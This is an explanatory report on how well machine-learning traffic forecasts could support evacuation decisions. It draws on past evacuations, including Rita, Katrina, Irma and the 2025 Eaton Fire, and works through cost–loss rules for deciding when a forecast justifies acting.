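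Officials wanted a forecast because reversing lanes takes time. They estimated that setting up the reversal on State Road 528 would take only three hours, but Florida allowed lane reversals only in daylight, so they still had to decide the day before. In South Carolina, crews took three hours to reverse lanes in Myrtle Beach during Hurricane Charley that year, and the state's emergency managers later recommended allowing at least four or five.

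### What staff look at during a storm

In 2004, Florida also had a more sophisticated tool than a website, a program called HEADSUP that it had been developing since 2000. HEADSUP took in live data from 27 traffic counters and produced hourly forecasts of travel demand. According to FHWA's workshop summary, it could estimate the effect of reversing lanes, support recommendations to the governor and predict how many people would need shelters. Managers need almost exactly these forecasts. But in both of its accounts of the I-75 decision, FHWA credits the traffic counts and doesn't mention HEADSUP.

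The evaluators saw something similar in Orlando's traffic center during Hurricane Charley. Operators monitored I-4 mainly by video and rarely consulted the speeds and counts from its detectors. When they wanted to know how much traffic was coming from Tampa, one of them phoned the traffic center there. The answer served as a demand forecast for the next hour or two.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the operators distrusted numbers. At the state's operations center, one person spent most of a shift watching the traffic counts, printing charts and taking notes by hand. Staff there had no tool that combined the counts with reports from the patrol and local centers. The evaluators thought a tool that did this and pointed out likely trouble spots would save time. Staff are more likely to use a forecast if it appears where they already look. Users in Louisiana similarly asked for a way to add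 IMRCP's data to their existing maps.

Florida's next attempt, a project called iFlorida, ran into other problems. It added 25 monitoring stations around the state and software to share their data with other agencies. Several agencies planned to install the software, then declined when it didn't work as expected. On most days, fewer than half of the statewide cameras provided video. No significant hurricane evacuation took place in 2006 or 2007, so even the parts that worked went untested, as also happened in Louisiana 15 years later.

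### Asking what would happen if

Managers often want to know what a decision will change, which a traffic forecast doesn't show. Bian's simulation package for New Orleans was designed to estimate this. A manager enters decisions, such as which zones to evacuate and when, and the program estimates results such as average travel time. The traffic simulation runs in the background, so the manager doesn't have to know how to operate it. Bian names the emergency operations staff of Louisiana's transportation department as the main intended users. The center that built the package also ran the 2025 study, which Bian describes as a test before the package's release for practical use.

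Bian identifies a serious obstacle to using the package during a live storm. It needs a synthetic population for the year of the storm, but the public data used to build one appear about two years late. In 2026, it would have the right population for a 2024 storm but not for one approaching the coast. Emergency managers could use an older population, but Bian warns against this because people move, especially after repeated disasters. IMRCP can use current traffic speeds, but unlike the package, it can't show what a different evacuation order would do.

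Texas avoids the problem by preparing evacuation scenarios in advance. Texas A&M Stories reports that researchers and officials from the region's public agencies together chose the 88 scenarios that now feed into HURREVAC. The officials have good reason to trust the numbers because they helped decide the assumptions behind them. But nobody can add a scenario for a storm that behaves in a way the group didn't imagine.

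Storms that strengthen quickly leave less time to plan and carry out an evacuation. KFF Health News reports that Louisiana's plan for reversing lanes requires several conditions to be met at least 72 hours before landfall. Forecasters first identified Ida as a tropical depression on the morning of August 26, 2021, about three days before it came ashore, so the state would have had to meet those conditions almost as soon as the storm formed. IMRCP's seven-day forecast wouldn't have helped, because it starts three days before landfall, when the deadline arrives. Louisiana's regular evacuation phases begin 50, 40 and 30 hours before tropical-storm winds, and the mayor of New Orleans said there wasn't enough time to carry them out safely.

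KFF Health News also reports that state officials have moved away from reversing lanes, which requires many staff and can interfere with response preparations. State representative Matt Willard has suggested widening highway shoulders instead, which would make short forecasts more useful. Florida's traffic managers face the same kind of storm, the subject of *Challenges in Evacuation Traffic Management during Rapidly Intensifying Hurricanes in Florida* (Manandhar, Mozumder and colleagues, 2026). Samiul Hasan co-wrote both this paper and the Florida forecasting studies.

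### Has a forecast improved an evacuation?

The studies of IMRCP and of the Florida and California models measure how closely the forecasts matched observed traffic. None shows that a deep-learning forecast got people out faster or more safely. The closest thing to evidence of a benefit comes from simulation, where nobody has to be persuaded to act on the forecast. Rafi and Hasan cite a 2016 study by Hashemi and Abdelghany in which a system that combined real-time traffic prediction with management strategies improved the simulated network's performance.

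The benefit would be hard to measure in a real evacuation, even if a hurricane came in time to test the forecasts. If IMRCP forecasts heavy congestion on I-10, the state opens the shoulder in response, and traffic keeps moving, the forecast will count as a false alarm even though it helped prevent the congestion. Comparing hurricanes won't settle the matter either, because the storms, the evacuation orders and the number of people on the road all differ.

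FHWA recommends that agencies run the system in real operations, which would at least reveal practical problems. To learn how it affects decisions, a state could save every forecast as it is issued, along with what staff expected at the time and what they did. In years without a hurricane, two groups of staff could work through a recording of Ida, one with IMRCP's forecasts and one with only the counts, cameras and phone calls they have now. Some of the forecasts should be wrong, so that the exercise also shows whether staff catch the errors. In Louisiana's 2022 walk-through, staff used the software with evaluators present and were asked what they thought of it, but not what they would have decided with and without it.

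## What past evacuations show about the cost of error

There is no good evidence yet of how much harm a bad neural-network forecast would do in an evacuation. But officials have always had to guess who will leave, when, and by which road, and some of their guesses have been badly wrong. None of the errors in hurricanes Katrina, Rita, Harvey and Irma or in the 2025 Los Angeles fires came from a neural network, though a network could make similar ones. The death tolls don't directly measure the harm each error did, because the storms and fires would have killed people anyway.

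### Too many cars in Houston, too few in New Orleans

In September 2005, less than a month after Katrina flooded New Orleans, Hurricane Rita appeared to be heading for the Houston area. Officials ordered people out of the low-lying coastal zones, but an estimated 2.5 million or more people left, far more than the orders covered. Planners call these extra departures a shadow evacuation.

Roy and colleagues, citing a 2006 analysis by Litman, describe the Houston evacuation before Hurricane Rita, with traffic jams 100 miles long, cars that ran out of fuel, and dozens of deaths from accidents and heat. Texas reversed highway lanes only after the jams had formed. Rita then turned east and came ashore near the Louisiana border. The National Hurricane Center attributes seven deaths directly to the storm, so the evacuation probably killed more people than the storm itself. That doesn't show that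 staying would have been safer, because nobody knew Rita would miss Houston.

The Rita evacuation shows what can happen when planners underestimate demand. Suppose a city's highways can carry 20,000 vehicles an hour, and planners expect 600,000 vehicles to leave evenly over 30 hours, which would just fill the highways. If 20% more leave in the same period, 120,000 vehicles are still waiting after 30 hours, and the last one waits six hours. If twice as many leave, the last one waits 30 hours. If 20% fewer leave, drivers save no time, because the expected number would not have caused a queue either. An underestimate can therefore delay drivers far more than an overestimate of the same size.

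During Katrina, by contrast, only 60% of the people planners considered vulnerable were willing or able to evacuate, according to the same analysis by Litman. New Orleans issued its mandatory order on the morning of August 28, less than a day before landfall. About a quarter of the city's households had no car, a fact officials could have learned from the census years earlier.

"Willing or able" combines two groups who need different help. People who have decided to stay may need a more persuasive warning, while people who can't leave need a bus. Even if a forecast that 60% would evacuate had been exactly right, managers couldn't have used it to work out how many buses to send. A traffic model could also have correctly forecast every car leaving the city while leaving out the people who stayed behind.

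### Houston decides not to evacuate

Rita influenced Houston's response to Hurricane Harvey 12 years later, when the city's leaders told residents to stay. The mayor argued that putting millions of people on the road would be more dangerous. Several counties on the Texas coast did order people to leave, so Roy and colleagues are too broad when they write that officials issued no evacuation orders during Harvey because of what had happened in Katrina and Rita.

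Harvey came ashore well southwest of Houston, and the main threat to the city was several days of extreme rain. Forecasters had warned of catastrophic flooding, but nobody could predict which streets would flood. A driver who left too late might have been caught on a flooded highway.

The decision left more people needing rescue than the 911 centers could handle. This doesn't show that the decision was a mistake, because no one knows how many people would have died in an evacuation.

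Officials could also have evacuated only the areas most likely to flood. Whether that would have worked depends on the size of the shadow evacuation, which is what they most needed to forecast. If they overestimated it because of Rita, they gave up a smaller evacuation that might have saved lives. Nobody can check whether they did, because the evacuation never took place. Neural networks have the same problem, because their training data show how people responded to the orders officials gave, but not how they would have responded to the orders officials decided against.

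### The right number of people on the wrong coast

Rahman and Hasan report that officials ordered about 6.5 million Florida residents to evacuate before Hurricane Irma in 2017. This figure is nearly twice their estimate of the number of people under mandatory orders at the peak, so it probably includes people under voluntary orders. Only two major interstates lead out of the state, and the evacuation caused severe congestion and crashes.

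Irma's projected path moved from Florida's east coast to its west coast overnight on September 8, about two days before landfall. Anyone who had driven from Miami to Tampa to escape the storm was now in its projected path. Tampa residents who had waited had to leave on highways that evacuees from the southeast were already using. The early departures were still reasonable, because officials who waited until the path was certain would have had too little time to clear either coast.

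An error like this can be missing from a forecast's score. Suppose a model forecasts 6,000 vehicles an hour on I-95 and 3,000 on I-75, and the traffic turns out to be the other way around. The forecast is off by 3,000 on each highway, but its total is correct. Roy and colleagues' model forecasts only the sum of one detector on each highway, so it could have scored perfectly while a manager sent tow trucks and fuel tankers to the wrong side of the state. Rahman and Hasan's model forecasts each detector separately, which at least reveals such errors.

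### Western Altadena waits nine hours

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:18 p.m. on January 7, 2025, in the mountains above Altadena, an unincorporated community in Los Angeles County. Pasadena Now reports that 18 of the 19 people killed by the fire lived west of Lake Avenue, which divides the community. At 7:26 p.m., the county ordered neighborhoods east of Lake Avenue to evacuate. It ordered the western side to evacuate at 3:25 a.m., about nine hours after the fire began.

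Most of the times in the table come from Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026). The 10:22 p.m. entry comes from a Fire Safety Research Institute timeline, as the Los Angeles Times reported it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:48 p.m. | The county sends advisory notices to 12 zones, none of them in western Altadena |
| 7:26 p.m. | The first evacuation orders go out, all for zones east of Lake Avenue |
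| 9:08 to 9:52 p.m. | Satellite images show the fire moving west across the mountainside, but commanders don't have them |
| 10:22 p.m. onward | Several radio calls report fire spreading west toward Lake Avenue |
| 11:49 p.m. | A battalion chief reports a building on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A sheriff's deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | A fire chief at the command post hears that the fire is spreading west and starts choosing zones to evacuate |
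| About 3:00 a.m. | The list of zones reaches the county's emergency operations center |
| 3:25 a.m. | Orders go out for 12 zones in western Altadena |
| 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front is a block west of Lake Avenue |

Commanders had expected the fire to move east, as the Kinneloa Fire had in the same mountains in 1993, and thought the zones already under orders left a large buffer to the west. Their forecast was based largely on that one earlier fire, and for several hours it seemed right because houses were burning in the east. High winds had grounded the aircraft that would normally have shown commanders where else the fire was going.

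Citygate concludes that there was "no failure" to request the western orders sooner, because commanders didn't learn of the spread into northwestern Altadena until about 2:18 a.m. That is hard to accept in full, because Citygate's own timeline shows that firefighters and deputies had been reporting fires west of Lake Avenue since before midnight. Citygate attributes many of the early fires in Altadena to fallen power lines or branches rather than the advancing fire front, but several houses burning in a windstorm are a good reason to warn the neighbors, whatever started the fires.

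Citygate's better argument is that commanders had too much to process. Between 1 a.m. and 2 a.m., crews were dealing with about 30 separate building fires, a new one every two minutes. From around midnight, commanders were also worried about a warning from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that a fire in any of four buildings there could be catastrophic. This helps explain why they missed the pattern, but the reports had still reached the people fighting the fire.

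There is also reason to be cautious about the "no failure" verdict because the county hired Citygate through its lawyers at the fire department's request. Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* notes that the state Attorney General has opened an investigation into the county's response. A later Fire Safety Research Institute report, commissioned by the governor, did find key failures by city and county agencies to plan, communicate and respond, according to MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026). Becker (2026), in *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*, emphasizes the report's conclusion that the fires overwhelmed a system never designed for them. In December 2026, the state auditor also cited delayed evacuation alerts, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts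 in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026).

The reviewers also disagreed about a six-minute phone call shortly before midnight. Field staff told the consulting firm McChrystal Group that they had suggested evacuating the foothills as far west as La Cañada. Citygate then found text messages, sent just after the call, that named only two zones in Sierra Madre, to the east. An amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) now says the messages don't confirm the suggestion. They don't disprove it either, since more may have been said on the call. The messages also show that the person running field operations was asking for evacuation orders that the county had issued for both zones about 20 minutes earlier.

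### What a better forecast could have changed

Even after the chief recognized the danger at 2:18 a.m., it took 67 minutes to send the orders. Choosing the zones and passing them on took about 42 minutes, and preparing and sending the alerts took another 25. If a household needs half an hour to pack and drive out, a forecast would have to arrive at least 97 minutes before the fire to be useful. Cutting the delay to 20 minutes would have helped residents as much as a forecast that arrived 47 minutes earlier.

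A fire-spread model might not have given that much warning. Citygate says such models work for vegetation but not for built-up areas, and that they need regular observations to correct them. Rafi and Hasan's traffic model would not have identified the danger either, because it reacts only once people are driving away.

A simple rule to warn the zones next to those under evacuation orders could have done more, but the county had no such policy. By 9 p.m. it had ordered people to leave zones immediately east of Lake Avenue, so under this rule people just across the street would have received a warning more than six hours before their evacuation order. The rule wouldn't have covered all of western Altadena at once, and some neighborhoods that never burned would have been warned too. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm those unnecessary warnings do.

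### An alert for one fire reaches the whole county

Two days later, at 3:56 p.m. on January 9, county staff issued an alert meant for the area near the Kenneth Fire, but it went to phones across a county of nearly 10 million people. In a letter to Congress, the county explained that staff had targeted the message correctly (Los Angeles County, 2025).

The fault was in the alert software, made by Genasys. According to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), the software failed to upload the outline of the evacuation area to the federal system that sends alerts to phones. Genasys believes a network disruption caused the failure. Without an outline, the alert went to the whole county, and the software didn't warn staff that this would happen. Staff canceled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds,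 but the correction took 20 minutes. The alert's wording was too vague for people outside the evacuation area to tell that it wasn't meant for them.

Some phones kept receiving old alerts over the following days. The county passed on an early explanation that phone towers were coming back online after losing power. Garcia's investigators instead blamed overloaded networks, alerts that stayed active too long, and messages without unique identifiers.

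The Kenneth alert could have had an effect similar to that of a forecast that puts the danger in the wrong place, although it wasn't a forecasting error. If 1% of the 10 million people had driven away, 100,000 more people would have been on the roads during a real evacuation. Genasys has since added a check that warns staff when an alert is about to go countywide. Any agency that connects a forecasting model to its alerts would need a similar check, because an accurate forecast won't help if the software loses the map of the area to be alerted.

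### Do people ignore the next warning?

Members of Congress claimed in a statement from the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia that the mistaken alerts "reduced the potential impact of future alerts." They gave no evidence, and research on the question is mixed.

The strongest evidence of harm from false alarms comes from tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the United States with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people. The study controlled for other influences on casualties, but areas with many false alarms may still differ in ways the data didn't capture.

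In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. The actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms didn't predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents also had little idea how high that share was, which makes it less likely that it discouraged them from sheltering. But people's survey answers may not match what they do, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths.

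Evacuating is also a much bigger decision than sheltering from a tornado, which may take a few minutes in a bathroom. A family that evacuates may lose several days' pay and spend hundreds of dollars on a hotel. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) is therefore more relevant. It studied residents of the Carolina coast after evacuation orders for two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the next time.

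Past experience can make people more or less likely to evacuate. Roy and colleagues cite research in which people who had evacuated before were more likely to leave again, and older research in which people who often faced hazards were more likely to stay. An unnecessary evacuation gives people experience of both evacuating and facing a hazard.

One mistaken warning probably does little lasting damage, especially if officials explain it quickly. That is less certain if a model triggers an unnecessary evacuation every year. Officials may also be more sensitive to false alarms than the public is. In Houston, the clearest change in behavior after Rita was among the leaders who had to decide whether to evacuate for Harvey.

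### Who pays for the error

An error that inconveniences one person can kill another. Suppose a warning arrives two hours before a fire. A household that needs 30 minutes to leave has 90 minutes to spare, while a care home that needs four hours is two hours short. If the warning comes an hour late, the household still gets out, but the care home has only one of the four hours it needs.

In Altadena, rescuers began evacuating the MonteCedro retirement community, two blocks west of Lake Avenue, at 4 a.m. The evacuation took several hours because they had to carry many residents down stairs. People were probably still inside when the fire front crossed Lake Avenue at about 5:13 a.m. Earlier that night, flames had threatened a convalescent hospital in Pasadena, and moving about 250 patients had occupied many firefighters and police.

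Evacuating a care home too readily can also kill people. During Rita, a bus carrying care-home residents caught fire near Dallas, and 23 of them died. But staying has risks even where the storm is weaker than expected. Irma's path moved away from Florida's east coast, yet 12 residents of a nursing home there, in Hollywood, died after the storm knocked out its air conditioning. Managers therefore can't protect care-home residents just by always ordering them out early, and a forecast of road traffic doesn't help much in deciding whether to move them.

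Some people are also less likely to receive a warning. Power failures shut down phone towers during the Los Angeles fires, according to LAist's *L.A. County report about Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings*. FOX LA's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports that wireless emergency alerts reach phones automatically, but residents have to sign up for several other warning services. An opinion article, CalMatters' *Did Altadena's unincorporated status play a role in safety lapses* (2026), cites a poll in which most Altadena residents said they had received no warning.

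Citygate found no sign that commanders based their decisions on race, age or income. That finding covers only their motives, and a system that treats everyone alike can still do more harm to people who need longer to leave or can't receive an alert. Forecasting models could worsen this disparity if agencies send help where the models predict heavy traffic, because traffic detectors don't count people without cars.

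Average errors can hide this harm. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) counts 100 evacuation orders for the Eaton Fire. If each zone counts as one order, and the 12 orders for western Altadena came six hours late while the rest came on time, the average delay would be only 43 minutes.

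## How accurate a forecast must be before a manager acts on it

How accurate a forecast must be depends on the decision. If opening a highway shoulder has few downsides and a traffic jam would do serious harm, a 20% chance of a jam may justify opening it, and even a rough forecast can show that the chance is that high. Reversing traffic on a highway or ordering a million people to leave has much bigger downsides and takes longer to arrange. For those decisions, a manager also needs an estimate of what the action would change.

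### The cost–loss rule

Suppose it costs C to act, and acting prevents a loss of L if the bad outcome occurs. A manager who acts pays C either way. A manager who doesn't act loses L with probability p, an average loss of p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

C < p × L, or p > C / L

C / L is the cost–loss ratio. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits this way of thinking about forecasts to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). L should include only the loss that the action would prevent. If opening a road shoulder costs $10,000 and would prevent half of the $100,000 loss from a jam, L is $50,000 and the ratio is 20%.

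Suppose a model forecasts that 5,700 vehicles an hour will reach a stretch of road that can carry 6,000, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 600. Capacity is half a standard deviation above the forecast, so the chance of overload is 31%. If opening the shoulder to traffic costs $10,000 and would prevent a $50,000 loss from overload, it is worth doing whenever the chance of overload is above 20%. The manager should therefore open the shoulder, even though the forecast is below capacity.

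A manager who waited for the forecast to pass 6,000 would act only when the chance of overload was above 50%. That cutoff is right only if the loss is twice the cost. With a cutoff of 20%, the manager should act once the forecast reaches about 5,495.

With a quantile forecast, the manager can reach the same answer without calculating a probability. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that someone with a cost–loss ratio of 20% can compare the limit with the 80% quantile, the value that demand should stay below 80% of the time. Here that value is 5,700 + 0.84 × 600, or about 6,200, which is above the limit.

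### Which errors change the decision

The rule assumes the stated probability is right. The table shows what happens if the model understates its typical error or forecasts too little traffic. The manager believes the standard deviation of the forecast error is 600 and acts when the stated probability is above 20%.

| Fault | Forecast | Chance the manager calculates | True chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
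| None | 5,700 | 31% | 31% | Act |
| True standard deviation is 1,200 | 5,700 | 31% | 40% | Act |
| Forecast is 300 too low | 5,400 | 16% | 31% | Don't act (wrong) |
| True standard deviation is 1,200 | 5,400 | 16% | 31% | Don't act (wrong) |

Doubling the true spread doesn't change the decision when the forecast is 5,700, because both probabilities are above 20%. A low bias of 300 vehicles leads to the wrong decision, and so would a low bias of just over 205, which is less than 4% of the traffic. The last row shows that spread also matters when the forecast is further below the limit.

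An error of 600 is realistic. Rafi and Hasan report an RMSE of 676 on I-75 for forecasts six hours ahead during Hurricane Milton, and 318 for forecasts one hour ahead. With those errors, a forecast of 5,700 means a 33% chance of overload if it is made six hours ahead, but only 17% if it is made one hour ahead. A manager would therefore be justified in opening the shoulder based on the six-hour forecast but not the one-hour forecast.

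These models probably also underestimate demand, because they learn from traffic flow, which understates demand once a queue forms. To estimate the chance of overload, an agency would need to forecast the traffic approaching from wider roads upstream, or estimate demand some other way. In hurricane forecasting, Molina (2023) found that underestimates of wind speed led to more damage and higher rebuilding costs.

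A manager who chooses a model by its overall accuracy can also choose the wrong one. Suppose a road is overloaded on 20 of 100 evenings, and acting costs $10,000 each time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads caught | 18 | 14 |
| Overloads missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 12 | 1 |
| Evenings it gets right | 86 | 93 |
| Total cost if acting prevents a $50,000 loss | $400,000 | $450,000 |
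| Total cost if acting prevents a $20,000 loss | $340,000 | $270,000 |

Model B is right more often, but it misses more overloads, so it costs more when overloads are expensive. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with real forecasts. In some southern European cities, a conventional weather model was more valuable than an AI model when protection was cheap compared with the potential loss, because it caught more events. When protection was expensive, the AI model was more valuable because it raised fewer false alarms.

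Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI weather model with a conventional one on decisions about frost, heat and wind power. Which model was better could change even between decisions that looked similar. They had to invent plausible costs because they couldn't find documented costs for any weather decision. An emergency agency would have to work out the costs of its own decisions before it could choose a traffic model by how well it supports them.

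### When to wait for a better forecast

Managers can often wait a few hours and decide with better information. Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, replace the choice between protecting and not protecting with a choice between protecting and waiting, which the manager faces again every six hours as a new forecast arrives. Their rule is to prepare if

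C < p × L − value of waiting

Suppose it is 6 a.m., the chance of overload is 31%, and opening the shoulder costs $10,000 and prevents a $50,000 loss. By 9 a.m., a new forecast will either raise the chance to 80%, with a probability of 30%, or lower it to 10%. These numbers are consistent with the 6 a.m. figure of 31% (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%). Opening the shoulder at 9 a.m. would cost $12,000 because crews would have to hurry.

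- Opening it now costs $10,000.
- Never opening it costs 0.31 × $50,000, or $15,500 on average.
- Waiting costs $12,000 if the chance rises, because the manager then acts, and 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000, if it falls. The average is 0.3 × $12,000 + 0.7 × $5,000, or $7,100.

The manager should wait, although acting now would be better than never acting. Acting now costs $10,000, while the expected cost is $7,100 for waiting and $15,500 for never acting. In Regnier and Harr's formula, the value of waiting is the difference between those two expected costs, or $8,400. Waiting would no longer be worthwhile if opening the shoulder late cost more than about $21,700, or if the crews couldn't finish in time.

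Low-cost preparations make it easier for managers to put off expensive decisions. South Carolina, for example, puts phone operators and state troopers on notice 72 hours before an evacuation begins, which commits the state to very little. A forecast can be accurate enough to justify this standby notice but still far too uncertain to justify an evacuation order.

### Applying the rule to four decisions

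The same rule works for staffing a phone line, where the manager must choose a number of operators. Suppose a forecast gives 200 calls an hour with a standard deviation of 50, and each operator can take 10. If the loss from leaving calls unanswered is five times the cost of the operator who would have taken them, the cost–loss ratio for an extra operator is 20%. The manager should therefore plan for the 80% quantile, which is 242 calls, and call in 24 operators instead of the 20 needed for the average. If the true standard deviation is 100, the right number is 28. The manager therefore needs to know the forecast's uncertainty as well as its average.

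The six-hour traffic models are best suited to deciding when to open a road shoulder to traffic. Rafi and Hasan note that agencies can base this decision on traffic-volume thresholds, and that small increases in demand can cause much longer delays when a road is nearly full. They argue that their redrawn graph helps with such decisions because it cuts the six-hour RMSE by 65 vehicles an hour, from 612 to 547. With this smaller error, a manager with a cost–loss ratio of 20% should act at a forecast of about 5,540 vehicles an hour instead of 5,485. The better model should also make fewer large mistakes, but these gains could easily matter less than an uncorrected bias that makes forecasts 205 vehicles an hour too low.

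Reversing lanes is harder to justify, because it costs more and officials have to decide much earlier. Roy and colleagues' average error was 25% for forecasts 15 hours ahead. For a forecast of 5,700, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1,800 if errors are normal, so the chance of overload is 43%. The chance would still be 20% with a forecast of 4,500, and would reach only 80% with a forecast of 7,500. A forecast this uncertain can settle the decision only if the cost–loss ratio is very low or very high, or the forecast is far from the road's capacity. Florida's old plan and Louisiana's plan both called for about 24 hours' notice, and forecasts that far ahead are probably even less certain.

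An evacuation order depends more on the storm than on traffic. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, estimated false alarm rates using a model of how Atlantic storms move. If officials want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. Even so, an evacuation with a 24% chance of being needed would be worthwhile if the loss it would prevent in a strike were at least 4.2 times its cost.

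A demand forecast can help by showing how long officials can wait. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, found that in some regions, every six hours cut from the notice an evacuation needs can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. In the Charleston area, for example, a reliable forecast that 50% of residents would comply, rather than 75%, could let the governor wait about 12 hours longer. But if the forecast was too low, people could still be on the road when the winds arrived, so it would be safer to plan for a high estimate of compliance than for the average.

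Earlier action isn't always better. *Evaluating impact-based forecasting models* tested rules for triggering aid before Typhoon Kammuri struck the Philippines in 2019. A machine-learning model triggered action 81 hours before landfall, but it identified only 3% of the affected municipalities, and 75% of its alerts were false. A simpler damage model would have triggered action nine hours later and identified 17%, with 40% false alerts. This was one typhoon with an unusually uncertain forecast, but it gives agencies good reason to ask what they gain from the extra hours.

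### Where the rule strains

To set the cutoff, someone has to put a dollar value on lives. Suppose an evacuation costs $100 million and would prevent 50 deaths if the storm hits. If planners value each life at $10 million, the cutoff is a 20% chance of a hit. At $20 million, it is 10%. Researchers can estimate the dollar value of some of the harm to people. FIU's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026) describes a cost–loss model for military bases that includes evacuation costs, lost trust and an average of $133,066 per injury. But data can't settle how much to spend to save a life. The rule at least makes that choice visible, since an official who would order this evacuation at 10% but not at 9% is valuing each life at about $20 million.

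The rule also relies on averages over many decisions, but a governor may face only a handful of major hurricanes, too few to expect the costs of false alarms and misses to balance out. The costs also aren't independent, because a false alarm may reduce trust in the next warning and make it less effective. Olivetti and colleagues include this loss of trust in their calculations, although research on whether false alarms reduce compliance is mixed.

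For rare disasters, a model has to distinguish between very small probabilities. If acting prevents a loss 200 times its cost, it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%, so the model has to tell a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that weather models provided little or no value for several kinds of event when the cost of acting was below 1% of the loss prevented. Such small probabilities are also hard to check. Among 300 forecasts of a 1% chance, a manager would expect three events, but one or five would be unsurprising.

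When precautions are this cheap, an agency may do better to take them every time a storm threatens than to use a model. A forecast is most useful when always acting and never acting would cost about the same. In the example with 100 evenings, both would cost $1 million if each overload cost $50,000, because the cost–loss ratio and the share of evenings with an overload would both be 20%. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) finds that forecasts have the greatest value when these two percentages are equal, so the rarer the event, the lower the cost–loss ratio at which a forecast helps most.

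Adding up losses can hide who bears them. An hour's delay for 10,000 drivers, at $20 each, comes to $200,000. If planners count only time and property, that delay will outweigh almost any harm to a few people waiting for a bus. Agencies can partly correct this by making a separate decision for people who need more time, with its own costs and deadline. If the law requires an agency to provide accessible transport, the agency also can't drop the service because the expected benefit is lower than the cost.

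### Forecasts don't show what a decision will do

To choose between ordering an evacuation and waiting, a governor needs to know how many people would leave in each case. Officials issue orders when a storm looks dangerous, and many people would then leave even without an order, so the difference between a traffic model's forecasts with and without an order doesn't measure the order's effect.

Suppose that in past storms, 60% of people in areas under evacuation orders left, compared with 20% in other areas. A model could estimate that an order raises the evacuation rate by 40 percentage points. But if the areas under orders were more exposed, and 45% of the people there would have left anyway, the order adds only 15 points. In a zone of 100,000 people, the model would predict 40,000 extra evacuees instead of 15,000.

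Rafi and Hasan acknowledge that their model has limited ability to test hypothetical plans. It would be especially poor at testing a new evacuation order, because it forecasts only six hours ahead and its data on orders is delayed by 18 hours.

Road controls cause a similar problem. Florida's sensors don't count vehicles on opened shoulders, so if drivers move there from the ordinary lanes, the counts may fall even as the road carries more traffic. A model trained on those counts could wrongly predict that opening a shoulder reduces traffic. To compare decisions, managers need either a simulation that explicitly represents the orders and the lanes or evidence from similar places where officials made different choices, though both have weaknesses.

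A published forecast can also change the traffic it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this effect, gives the example of people leaving a concert who all take the route that an app predicts will be fastest, which makes that route slow.

Suppose a forecast predicts 7,000 vehicles an hour on one evacuation route and 4,000 on another, and each can carry 6,000. If 1,000 to 2,000 drivers an hour switch to the second route, neither route will exceed its capacity. If 3,000 switch, the second route will get 7,000 and jam instead of the first. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) reports that drivers in laboratory experiments chose routes almost optimally when they received individual recommendations to stay on their route or switch. That would be harder in a wildfire, when few people would accept a slower route to benefit others.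 A forecast of a 14-hour drive could even lead some people to stay in danger.

These reactions can make a model look worse than it is, as when a successful warning counts as a false alarm, but they can also make it look better. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) gives a simulated example in which a navigation system appears optimal because it is scored on traffic patterns it helped create.

### How to test a model before relying on it

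An agency could find out most of what it needs to know with existing data and one or two storm seasons of live trials:

1. Hold out each past disaster in turn, train the model on the others, and give it only the storm forecasts, orders and sensor data that were available at each hour.
2. Compare it with "the same as now", "the same hour yesterday" and "the same hour last week". If it can't beat the best of these at the horizon the decision requires, the agency should use the baseline.
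3. Score the affected detectors and the surge hours separately, and report whether the errors run high or low. Include the hours when the model predicted a surge that never came, because scoring only the real surges would reward a model that always forecasts too much.
4. Check calibration near the cutoff. If the agency plans to act at 20%, it should collect the occasions when the model gave a chance of about 20% and count how often the road was overloaded, storm by storm.
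5. Switch off whole groups of sensors, as a power failure would. Rafi and Hasan tried this for a single detector, but a real test would cover many locations and include the loss of the detector whose traffic the model is forecasting.
6. Run the model silently during a real storm. Staff make decisions as they do now, without seeing its forecasts, while the agency saves both the forecasts and what staff expected. Nobody reacts to the forecasts, so they can't change the traffic.
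7. Decide in advance when to stop using the model, such as when a third of the sensors on a route have failed or the number of people under orders is beyond anything in the training data. Staff should practice going back to counts, cameras and phone calls.

The agency should also fix its cutoff before the test, because a manager has to choose one without knowing which will work best. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) notes that its estimates of economic value use the best of the cutoffs it tried, so they show what the forecasts could be worth, not what they would have been worth with a cutoff chosen in advance.

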